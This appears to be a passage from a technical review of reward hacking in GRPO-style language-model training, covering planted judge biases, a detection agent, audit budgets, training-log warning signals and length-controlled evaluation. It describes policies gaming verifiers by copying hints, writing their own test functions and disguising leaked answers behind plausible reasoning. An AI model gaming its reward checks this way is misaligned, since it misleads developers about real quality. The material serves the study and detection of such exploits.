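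## Experiments that compare the training judge with a more reliable one

Unlike Su, experimenters who deliberately bias the judge know which feature the policy can exploit. If they also score the same answers without the added bias, they can estimate when the exploit begins to spread. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for rubric rewards, where an LLM judge scores answers against a list of criteria.

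### A planted bias and the reward gap

One judge gives each answer a clean score for how well it meets the criteria. A second judge looks for a single chosen feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds the feature and $b = 0$ if it doesn't. The policy trains on

$$r_{\text{proxy}}=r_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b,$$

with a bonus $\alpha$ of 0.5 in the main runs. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and GRPO trained Qwen3-4B as the policy.

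Wang and colleagues planted one of four biases in each run: a preference for certain words or stock phrases, a warm closing, praise of the answer itself, or a rigid three-part layout. They tested each bias on VerInstruct, a set of tasks with detailed instructions, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, for a total of eight runs.

The reward gap at a training step is the average difference between the proxy reward and the clean score. The clean score cancels out, so the gap equals $\alpha$ times the share of answers in which the second judge found the feature. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers had the feature. The gap therefore measures how common the exploit has become, while any loss of quality can be seen only in the clean score.

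To date the onset of an exploit, Wang and colleagues combined the gap with a text search.

1. At each step, they computed the gap and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature.
2. They averaged both numbers over a window of five steps.
3. They found the first step at which the gap reached a threshold (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) and the share reached another (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%).
4. They repeated this for all 12 pairs of thresholds. The most frequent result became the onset, and the earliest and latest results gave a range.

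The rule gives a consistent reference point, which Wang and colleagues don't claim is the true starting moment.

### Which biases the policy learned

The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs, and in those six the proxy reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The policy did not learn the warm closing on VerInstruct or the three-part layout on HealthBench, possibly because those features were too rare there.

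| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, stock phrase | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench, warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |

The damage also appeared on other benchmarks. On IFBench, which uses programs to score responses, the untrained model scored 31.7, a model trained on the clean score alone scored 33.3, and the model that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 23.7.

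On HealthBench, the models that learned the stock phrase and the warm closing scored 44.4 and 43.2. Both scores are slightly above the untrained model's 42.8 but below the 47.4 achieved by training on the clean score. A comparison with the untrained model alone would not have shown this loss. Wang and colleagues found it because they also ran the training without the planted bias.

### Discoverability and exploitability

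Wang and colleagues describe each bias by its discoverability and exploitability. Discoverability is how quickly the policy finds the bias, which they infer from the onset. Exploitability is how quickly the policy then increases its use of the feature.

They explain discoverability with an odds ratio: the odds of finding the feature in good answers (clean score above 0.5) divided by the odds in other answers. If 10% of the other answers praise themselves, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of good answers do. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is already more common in good answers, so training reinforces it along with them even without a bonus. Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio was associated with an earlier onset.

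Six runs are little evidence for a general rule, and a further test weakens the case for one. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with other bonus sizes and concluded that the relationship held throughout. However, at bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the stock phrase appeared about 190 steps earlier than the layout despite having a lower odds ratio (0.79 against 0.88, and 0.87 against 0.95). The odds ratio also leaves out how often the feature occurs, which mattered when Lyu and colleagues predicted exploits before training.

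The same test shows what the size of the bonus does:

| Bonus $\alpha$ | Layout: onset | Layout: steps from 20% to 30% of answers | Stock phrase: onset | Stock phrase: steps from 20% to 60% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 316 | 140 | 133 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 301 | 140 | 91 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 262 | 143 | 70 | 20 |

A larger bonus made the onset earlier, but at every bonus size the layout took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this slow spread to the difficulty of producing the layout. When they directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and each of the other three in at least 95%.

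GRPO's normalisation may also contribute, because it cancels out the size of the bonus in groups whose clean scores are tied.

### An agent that searches the training log

Wang and colleagues also built a Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model with tools for analysing a finished training log. It receives the prompts, answers, criteria and proxy rewards, but not the clean scores or any information about the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, identifies a feature the policy may be exploiting, and measures how common that feature is at different steps. It then samples more steps around the point where the feature becomes more common, to estimate when the exploitation began.

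The table compares the agent with two alternatives that used the same model, Qwen3.5-plus. One was Claude Code, a general coding agent. The other was a simple monitor that read three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Run | Reference onset | Detection agent | Claude Code | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |
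| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 | missed |
| HealthBench, stock phrase | 91 | 86 | 96 | missed |
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 | 75 | 91 | missed |

The detection agent was off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for Claude Code. Most of the detection agent's error came from the layout run, where the reference range spans 142 steps. Four of its six estimates fell within the reference ranges, and the other two missed by five and six steps.

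All six runs contained reward hacking, so the test does not measure the agent's false-alarm rate on healthy runs. The agent's diagnosis could also be less precise than its timing. In the stock-phrase run, it named length inflation as the mechanism, although it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence.

Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone is not enough to tell whether accepted answers are wrong. The agent's success is consistent with this proof because the agent also uses a language model's general knowledge of what a good answer looks like. The proof does mean that the agent can miss errors that such knowledge doesn't expose.

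### A verifier that checks two digits out of twelve

Moya and colleagues also ran a GRPO experiment in which the true reward was exact. Each prompt gives six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a table that replaces each digit with two digits. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 11, the input 121122 becomes 211121211111. An answer is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so a policy that copies the hint gets full reward.

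A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, first learned to solve the task and was then also trained on examples that copied the hint. In a last round of fine-tuning, 30% of the examples were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% ended in a wrong digit so that the verifier would reject them. GRPO training then ran for 20 rounds, with eight answers to each of two prompts per round and no KL penalty.

| Policy | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
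|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing all accepted answers | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, auditing half of them | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Plain GRPO nearly eliminated correct answers while raising the reward almost to its maximum. These results are averages over five training seeds, and the reward rose and correctness fell in all five. Because fine-tuning had already taught the policy the exploit, the experiment shows how GRPO spreads a known exploit but provides little evidence about whether the policy would have found it unaided.

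### When accepted errors take over

The paper also derives a condition for when wrong answers make up a growing share of the accepted ones. It sorts answers into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected answers ($N$). For each class, let $s$ be the gradient of the log of the class's total probability, which is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters makes that class more likely fastest. If $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then $q$ grows exactly when

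$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

Moya and colleagues call the part with $q$ "hack bias". It is never negative, and it increases as errors become more common, because more of the rewarded examples are then errors. They call the dot product "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour errors over correct answers, and it can be negative enough to stop the errors from spreading.

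In the simplest case, there is one answer of each kind, and each has its own adjustable parameter. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so errors' share of the accepted answers grows only if it is already more than half. In the digit experiment, it was 56% before GRPO began.

A neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so the threshold can be lower. In a simulation with a small network, when errors made up 30% of accepted answers at the start, they kept spreading until correctness fell. When they made up 10% at the start, correctness rose throughout the recorded period.

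The share of correct answers can rise even when $q$, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, also rises. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 90% and $q$ rises from 20% to 40%, the share of correct answers rises from 48% to 54%.

The condition applies to the policy at one moment and assumes exact gradients and a fixed verifier. It also requires correctness labels, so a developer can't tell from the reward alone whether it holds. Moya and colleagues get these labels by checking the full answer for some accepted responses, and they use these audits to steer training.

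1. They audit each accepted answer with a fixed probability. At a probability of one quarter, each error found counts as four.
2. They estimate which change in the parameters would make accepted errors more likely.
3. They remove the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate.
4. They subtract the rest from the GRPO update.

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 checks per run on average and left 95.2% of answers correct. Skipping the third step gave similar final results, but with full auditing, correctness rose more slowly.

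### How many answers to check

A developer who doesn't yet know whether an exploit exists can start with a random sample of high-reward answers. If a share $e$ of them are exploits, the chance that $n$ checks find at least one is $1-(1-e)^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

With 5% exploits this gives 58.4, so the developer must check 59 answers. Fifty would give a 92% chance.

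| Share of exploits among high-reward answers | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

When exploits make up a small share of high-reward answers, the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is roughly 3 divided by that share. If 59 random checks find none, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of high-reward answers are exploits.

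These numbers hold only if the checker recognises every exploit. If it recognises only four in five, detecting an exploit share of 5% takes 74 checks instead of 59. The answers should also come from different prompts, because rollouts in the same group often share an exploit, and checking a second rollout from the group then adds little information.

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first

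Once an exploit is spreading, random checks may be a poor use of a limited budget. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to choose which answers to check during GRPO training. An easy-to-run "weak" verifier scores every answer, and a reliable "strong" verifier checks some of those that pass.

The main experiment used programming problems from LeetCode. The policy, Qwen3-4B, could pass the weak verifier by writing its own test function, which the grader ran. The strong verifier was the problem's real test suite. Training began from a checkpoint where 24% of rollouts were exploits and ran for 40 steps, each with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt.

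Li and colleagues' method, low-pass budgeted audits, works in four steps.

1. Set the budget as a share of all weak passes in the batch, here 33%.
2. Sort the groups by how many of their answers passed, with the fewest first.
3. Audit every pass in each group, in that order, until the next group no longer fits in the budget. Audit that group with a probability that makes the expected number of checks equal the budget.
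4. Give each exploit that the strong verifier catches a penalty in place of its reward.

Suppose four groups have 2, 4, 6 and 12 passes, and the budget is 8 checks. The first two groups use 6 checks. With 2 checks left, the method audits the third group with probability one third and skips the fourth.

The method starts with these groups because GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when it is rare. In a group of 16, an exploit gets an advantage of 2.56 if it is one of two passing answers, but only 0.56 if it is one of twelve.

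The size of the penalty matters too. In this environment, a passing answer earns 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Suppose a group has four exploits and twelve failures. If the caught exploits get 0.5, every reward is the same and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues give them −2.5 instead, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. The exploits' advantage is then −1.68, compared with +1.68 if they had gone uncaught, so training suppresses them as strongly as it would have reinforced them.

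| Checks on LeetCode, with the −2.5 penalty | Exploits in the last ten steps, three seeds |
|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | below 0.4% |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% |

Without audits, the share of exploits reached 53% in the one run reported. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many checks as either random method, because the budget shrank as exploits disappeared. Both choices in the design were necessary. When caught exploits received 0.5, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left 46% exploits, and auditing eight random groups left 42%.

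Accuracy on new LeetCode problems barely differed between the methods, so the exploits had mostly replaced failed attempts rather than correct solutions. In the Countdown-Code environment, where the policy could pass by rewriting the target number, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first left 0.08% exploits, compared with 50% when auditing random groups. The policy trained this way also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems, although this comparison used only one seed.

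The failure of random auditing here doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' success with it, because they gave each detected error more weight when they audited fewer answers. The random methods in the table used the same penalty at any audit rate. When Li and colleagues scaled up the corrections from random audits in Countdown-Code, exploits fell to about 2% or less. But accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with their own method, probably because a few heavily weighted checks make the updates noisy.

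Their method also has limits. With a budget of 10% of weak passes, 40% to 45% of answers were still exploits at the end, while a budget of 20% was enough. All the runs started after the exploit had appeared and lasted only 40 steps, so they don't show whether the exploit would return later.

The checked answers also can't be used to estimate how common exploits are. In the first five steps of one seed, 62.5% of the checked answers were exploits with this method, compared with 45.9% under random group selection. A developer who uses this method should keep some random checks for monitoring.

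### The stronger judge is also a proxy

A more reliable judge still approximates what the designers want, so a policy may learn to exploit its errors too. Wang and colleagues checked their clean judge by having two of them score answers from 24 evaluation steps with the same criteria. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports the clean score as a measure of quality, but the judge could still make large errors on a particular style of answer.

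"Clean" also means only that the score contains no planted bonus. Any bias that Qwen3.5-27B already had is still in the clean score, so it cancels out of the reward gap. The clean score was also part of the training reward, so a rise in it could come from reward hacking. A fall is much stronger evidence of a real change in quality, because training rewarded the policy for keeping the score high.

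Moya and colleagues avoid the problem in their digit task, where a program can check the whole answer. They note that inaccurate audits can weaken the correction in other settings. Their proof also applies to a stronger judge, whose verdicts alone can't show which answers it was wrong to accept.

Li and colleagues assume that the strong verifier is reliable and warn that training would otherwise push the policy towards the verifier's blind spots. For example, suppose two of four answers are exploits, and both pass the weak verifier. Before any audit, each exploit has an advantage of +0.87, using the sample standard deviation as Li and colleagues do. If the strong verifier catches one exploit and accepts the other, their rewards become −2.5 and 3.5, and the other two answers get 0.5 each. The accepted exploit's advantage rises to +1.22, so training reinforces it more strongly than it would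 have without the audit.

Li, Woo and colleagues, who studied the conflict between correctness and brevity, suggest deciding which of several rewards to trust by training briefly on each one alone and choosing the one that changes the policy least. Their reasoning is that an easily exploited reward may push the policy far towards a shortcut. This method chose the correctness reward in every setting they tested. But a judge that already rewards the policy's bad habits would also change it little, so the test can't replace checking the answers.

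People can make that check on a random sample of the answers that both judges accept. If they find no errors in a sample of 59, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the answers both judges accept at that stage of training are wrong. Later checkpoints need fresh samples, because continued training may favour whatever errors remain.

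## Signals in the training log and the sampled text

Running human checks and second-judge audits on every rollout is impractical, so a developer needs simpler signals to decide when to look closely. The reward curve alone isn't enough. When Moya and colleagues repeated their digit experiment from a different fine-tuning mixture, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8%, as it might in a successful run, while correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

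Many developers train with TRL, an open-source library. Its documentation page, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, lists what the library logs by default.

| Signal | In TRL's default log? |
|---|---|
| Mean answer length | yes, for all answers and for those that ended by themselves |
| Upper tail of length | only the maximum, no percentiles |
| Share of truncated answers | yes |
| Correlation of reward and length within groups | no |
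| Share of zero-variance groups | yes |
| KL divergence | only if its weight $\beta$ is above zero (the default is 0) |
| Token entropy | yes, as an average |
| Similarity of answers across prompts | no |

The list also lacks a repetition measure and a breakdown of length by correctness. A developer can use saved prompts, answers and rewards to compute all the missing signals except KL divergence.

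### Length, its upper tail and truncation

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers lengthened steadily while its accuracy rose, so a steady drift in mean length does not by itself establish reward hacking. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a guide for practitioners, overstates the link when it says that such a drift "almost always" indicates reward hacking.

A change in the training prompts can also lengthen answers. *NGRPO* (2025) reports longer answers and lower average rewards during training for two methods that drop groups in which every answer is correct. The remaining problems are harder and need longer reasoning. Measuring length on a fixed set of evaluation prompts removes this effect.

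In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training failures on small budgets, Verma (2026) also tracks tokens per correct answer, which is mean length divided by accuracy. If answers grow from 800 to 1,200 tokens while accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, the figure stays at 2,000. If accuracy stays at 40%, it rises to 3,000. The accuracy has to come from an independent check. Even then, a rise doesn't prove padding, because the last few hard problems can take far more tokens than the first easy ones.

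Loops and filler often affect only a few answers at first, so they show in the upper tail of the length distribution before they move the mean much. The maximum length that TRL logs is a poor measure of this tail, because one endless loop in a batch of 128 answers puts it at the token limit, and further loops don't change it. The 95th percentile reaches the limit only when about seven answers do.

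When the share of truncated answers rises, more answers may be looping, or sound reasoning may no longer fit within the length limit. A developer can distinguish the two by rerunning some of the affected prompts with a higher limit and checking whether the answers finish correctly or keep looping. Von Csefalvay also suggests comparing the rewards of truncated and complete answers. A program cut off halfway may fail to compile and so score zero however good it was, which trains the policy to write short programs.

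Truncated answers also raise the overall mean length, even when the other answers are no longer than before. TRL's separate mean for complete answers excludes them.

Length can also fall during an exploit, as it did when Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed to a few stock phrases. Von Csefalvay's sample code warns when the standard deviation of length within groups drops below 10 tokens. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and a task with one-word answers would trigger the warning constantly. The code also reads a metric that is not on TRL's list, so it gives no warning unless the developer logs that metric separately.

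### Does the longer answer in a group score higher?

Von Csefalvay also recommends tracking the correlation between reward and length. Within a group, it is

$$c=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\cdot\frac{T_i-\bar T}{\operatorname{std}(T_1,\dots,T_G)}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, $T_i$ its length and $\bar T$ the group's mean length. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, because an advantage is already a standardised reward. A positive value means that longer answers tend to have higher advantages. For answers of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens with rewards of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, $c$ is 0.8.

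Pooling all prompts can reverse the sign of the correlation. Suppose an easy prompt has answers of 200 and 300 tokens with rewards of 0.8 and 0.9, and a hard one has answers of 900 and 1,000 tokens with rewards of 0.2 and 0.3. The longer answer has the higher reward in both groups, so $c$ is 1 in each, but the correlation over all four answers is −0.95, which mostly reflects the difference in difficulty between the prompts.

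The correlation between reward and length is rarely zero, even before training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 for three existing reward models on RewardBench2, a benchmark for such models. Two of the three came from a series trained to have no length bias. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better. A rise from the run's starting value is therefore more informative than the value itself.

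The correlation $c$ from a single group is weak evidence, because with eight rollouts and no real relationship between length and reward, it typically differs from zero by about 0.38. Averaging over 32 groups reduces this to about 0.07. The correlation can also fall once an exploit is complete, because if every answer is padded to the same length, length no longer separates high rewards from low ones.

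### Zero-variance groups and the spread of rewards

A growing share of zero-variance groups can mean that every answer in some groups uses an exploit. The share also grows when the policy masters easy prompts, or when new prompts are so hard that every answer fails. Groups that all pass should be logged separately from groups that all fail. If the growth is in the passing groups, hard prompts don't explain it, and reading a few of those groups helps distinguish an exploit from mastery.

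verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, the documentation of a library that trains diffusion models, treats a share that stays above 0.5 as a sign that rewards have saturated or that the prompts have the wrong difficulty. This too is a rule of thumb, and it depends on group size. If each rollout passes independently with probability $p$, the expected share is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

At a pass rate of 95%, this gives 66% for groups of 8 and 44% for groups of 16, so the same successful policy would trigger the warning at one group size but not the other.

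According to verl-omni, the average spread of rewards within groups usually starts to fall before the share of zero-variance groups rises sharply. *RLNVR* (2025) reports rewards from a GRPO run that fits this pattern.

| Steps | Lowest and highest reward in a sample group of eight | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–80 | 0.21 and 0.48 | 0.364 | 0.072 |
| 80–100 | 0.35 and 0.38 | 0.360 | 0.013 |

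The mean barely changed, but the spread shrank by more than 80%. After step 100, all eight rollouts in a group were the same title and link. The smaller spread therefore provided up to 20 steps of warning in this run, although two sample groups from one run are weak evidence.

*RLNVR* calls this reward hacking and suggests that identical answers attracted the policy because they produce no gradient. But a zero gradient can only keep the policy at those answers once it has reached them. The paper also mentions that the stock answer avoided penalties, which is a more plausible cause. The reward did not rise in the printed groups, so on that evidence the run collapsed without reward hacking.

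Von Csefalvay sets a warning threshold at a reward standard deviation of 0.05, which would have caught this collapse. He describes the standard deviation as the strength of the learning signal, but standard GRPO divides by it, so a group with a small standard deviation gets advantages as large as any other. The threshold also depends on the reward scale, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the standard deviation by ten.

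Sources also define `reward_std` differently. Von Csefalvay reads TRL's `reward_std` as the spread within groups, but Hugging Face now defines it over the whole batch. The training library swift uses the same name for the average within-group spread. If one group scores all 1s and another all 0s, the batch figure is 0.5, which looks healthy, but the within-group figure is 0.

### KL divergence and token entropy

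KL divergence rose sharply with the collapse to stock phrases that Zhao and colleagues described, and Verma treats such spikes as a common sign of reward hacking or instability. Harmless spikes also occur. *EP-GRPO* reports brief ones at steps where the policy met unusual or difficult reasoning, in runs that earned higher rewards than plain GRPO. The divergence did not keep growing in those runs, so a sustained climb is more suspicious than a single peak.

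Verma suggests a maximum KL divergence of about 0.5 and calls his thresholds "starting points, not universals". TRL does not log the KL divergence by default. Setting $\beta$ to a tiny positive number makes TRL log it with almost no effect on training, though TRL then has to run the reference model too.

Token entropy measures how undecided the policy is about its next token:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v$$

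where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If only two tokens are possible, a split of 86 to 14 gives an entropy of 0.40 and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06. Verma considers entropy the most predictive signal. He describes a slide from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a sign of impending collapse, and advises intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps.

Entropy also falls when a policy becomes confident in correct answers, so interpreting a drop requires checking accuracy too. Entropy can also stay high during an exploit if the policy spreads probability across many empty answers, and random filler can raise it further.

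### Similar answers to different prompts

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, separates how much the reasoning varies for a fixed prompt from how much it depends on the prompt, measured as mutual information. Token entropy doesn't distinguish the two.

| | Reasoning depends on the prompt | Reasoning ignores the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Varied for the same prompt | diverse reasoning | template collapse |
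| Nearly fixed for the same prompt | compressed reasoning | low-entropy collapse |

A policy that picks uniformly at random from four stock answers, whatever the question, has an entropy of $\log 4 = 1.39$ for each prompt. A policy that picks the same way from four good answers written for each question has the same entropy, but only this second policy has mutual information between prompts and answers.

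To estimate the mutual information, a developer can sample one answer $z_i$ for each of $N$ prompts $x_i$ and compute

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi(z_i\mid x_i)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\pi(z_i\mid x_j)}.$$

This measure compares an answer's probability under its own prompt with its average probability under all N prompts. The result is 0 if the prompts make no difference and at most $\log N$. With 64 prompts, the policy has to score 4,096 prompt-answer pairs.

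Comparing the texts directly is simpler. If $S_i$ is the set of n-grams in answer $i$, the similarity of two answers is the share of their n-grams that they have in common:

$$J(i,j)=\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}.$$

The average similarity between answers to unrelated prompts rises towards 1 as the policy collapses to a sentinel output. In Zhao and colleagues' run, 94% of answers were one phrase and 3% were another, so two randomly chosen answers would have been identical about 88% of the time.

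Some sentinel outputs have little text in common. Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote incoherent text but always put 1 in the answer box, so the extracted final answers need to be compared separately. The title-and-link answers in *RLNVR* could also differ between prompts because each contained a title. Removing words that come from the prompt before comparing these answers would reveal the template they share.

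Required tags, a fixed layout or a choice between two labels make answers similar even without reward hacking, so the baseline is the starting model's similarity on the same prompts. Comparing rollouts for one prompt can't replace this test, because eight similar solutions to an easy problem may all be correct.

### How early and how reliably do the signals warn?

Verma claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. He bases this on his own experiments, mostly with small computing budgets, and gives no count of false alarms in healthy runs.

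It also fits collapse better than reward hacking, where the reward curve may never drop. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The useful lead time for hacking is the gap between a signal and the fall in true reward, and he does not measure that gap.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026) divides the rate of progress in held-out reward by the rate of progress in training reward. This ratio is near 1 in a healthy run and approaches 0 when training reward keeps rising but held-out reward does not. With groups of four, the ratio stayed below 1 throughout training for Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat.

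The paper calls this a signature of hacking, but ordinary overfitting to the training prompts would look the same. The ratio can also miss an exploit that works on new prompts. Su's run, for example, raised the judged score on both HotpotQA and SimpleQA, so the two curves rose together.

None of these sources tests a warning threshold on a mixed set of healthy and hacked runs, so the share of alarms that would be real is unknown. A developer with logs from earlier healthy runs can measure how often each threshold would have raised a false alarm. Using several thresholds together makes a false alarm more likely. If seven independent signals each misfire in 5% of healthy runs, at least one misfires in about 30% of them. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts someone to read fifty answers, but it is too high if each alarm stops the run.

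### A higher average with no gain at either length

After an alarm flags answer length, the next step is to measure how much of the reward gain came from longer answers. In a hypothetical run, short answers score 1.0 and long ones 2.0, both before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of short answers | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward of long answers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of long answers | 20% | 80% |
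| Mean reward | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The mean rises by 0.6 although neither kind of answer scores any higher. In general, with $w_b$ for the share of answers in length bin $b$ and $m_b$ for their mean reward, the change splits into two parts:

$$\Delta R=\sum_b \bar w_b\,\Delta m_b+\sum_b \bar m_b\,\Delta w_b$$

where a bar marks the average of the values before and after training. The first sum is the gain at fixed length and the second comes from the shift in lengths. Here they are 0 and 0.6. If long answers had also improved to 2.2, the mean would have risen by 0.76, with 0.10 at fixed length and 0.66 from the shift.

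The calculation shows where the reward gain arose, but not whether the answers improved. If independent raters also prefer the long answers because they include steps that the short ones omit, the policy has improved by writing long answers more often. If the raters find long and short answers equally good, the extra reward came from padding. Holding length fixed would remove the whole gain in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

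### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval applies a similar idea to win rates. On each of 805 instructions, a GPT-4 Turbo judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to these verdicts:

$$P(\text{win})=\operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta}{\operatorname{std}(\Delta)}+\psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

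Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ set how much length and difficulty matter for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so further increases in the length difference have less effect.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, leave the other two terms unchanged, and average the predictions over all the instructions. Suppose $\theta=-0.4$, $\phi=0.8$ and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring difficulty, the predicted win rate is 55% with the length term and 40% without it.

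The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. Asking the baseline model for detailed answers instead of concise ones raised its raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but raised its corrected rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.07$).

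Developers can exploit the correction by truncating a model's bad answers to a few characters. The regression may then attribute the losses to brevity and predict a high win rate at equal length. This truncation raised a GPT-4 score from 3.7 to 25.9. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$, which lowered the manipulated score to 12.2.

Later work found that requested length still affects the length-controlled win rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) makes the more basic objection that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the data contain no evidence of how it would do at equal length. The benchmark has no check for this.

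The objection matters most for runs with severe length inflation, such as that of Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter chat model. If few of that model's answers after plain GRPO were as short as the baseline's, the measured fall in its controlled win rate depends heavily on the shape of the regression curve.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) argues that longer answers win more often mainly because they carry more information, which supports the worry that controlling for length hides real improvement. However, the paper measures information as conditional entropy, which random words would also raise, so a higher value doesn't show that the additional text is useful.

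### MCPO: better answers that are also longer

A recent mathematics experiment shows how hard it can be to separate length from other causes. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed how GRPO spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens. Their method, MCPO, identifies tokens where the policy's two most likely choices had similar probabilities. These tokens get more of the credit when the answer's advantage is positive and less of the penalty when it is negative.

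| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B-Base | GRPO | 29.40% | 1,208 |
| MiniCPM5-2B-Base | MCPO | 35.95% | 3,275 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 23.04% | 1,621 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MCPO | 27.79% | 3,697 |

MCPO scored higher than GRPO in all eight paired comparisons, five with the first model and three with the second. But runs with longer answers also scored higher, with correlations between length and accuracy of 0.87 and 0.97. The two largest gains came where the GRPO model wrote unusually short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens. Part of MCPO's advantage may come from avoiding such short answers.

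Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the effect of the credit rule from that of length. They name the missing controls: a GRPO run with answers as long as MCPO's, a run that assigns credit using random scores, a run of the same code with the reweighting switched off, and a comparison with an earlier entropy-based rule.

These controls would help explain the gain rather than establish whether it is real. Training rewarded correct final answers and penalized very long ones, and accuracy rose on separate benchmark problems. Even if a comparison at equal length found no difference between the methods, the MCPO models would still solve more problems, using two to three times as many tokens per answer.

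## Detectors that use truncated reasoning, gradients and internal states

Measures of length, repetition and similarity across prompts cannot detect an exploit that leaves the text looking normal. For example, a policy can write a page of plausible mathematics but take its final answer from somewhere else. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) calls this implicit reward hacking.

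One of their problems concerns a horse that earns and pays carrots as it moves around a chessboard. The prompt began with "0.", which looked like a problem number but was the correct answer. The trained policy calculated a gain of 2 carrots, then expressed doubt about that result and concluded that the answer was 0. This looks like an ordinary correction to a reader who doesn't know about the hidden answer. Checking against an answer key wouldn't reveal the hack either, because the final answer is right.

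### TRACE: how early a policy can earn the reward

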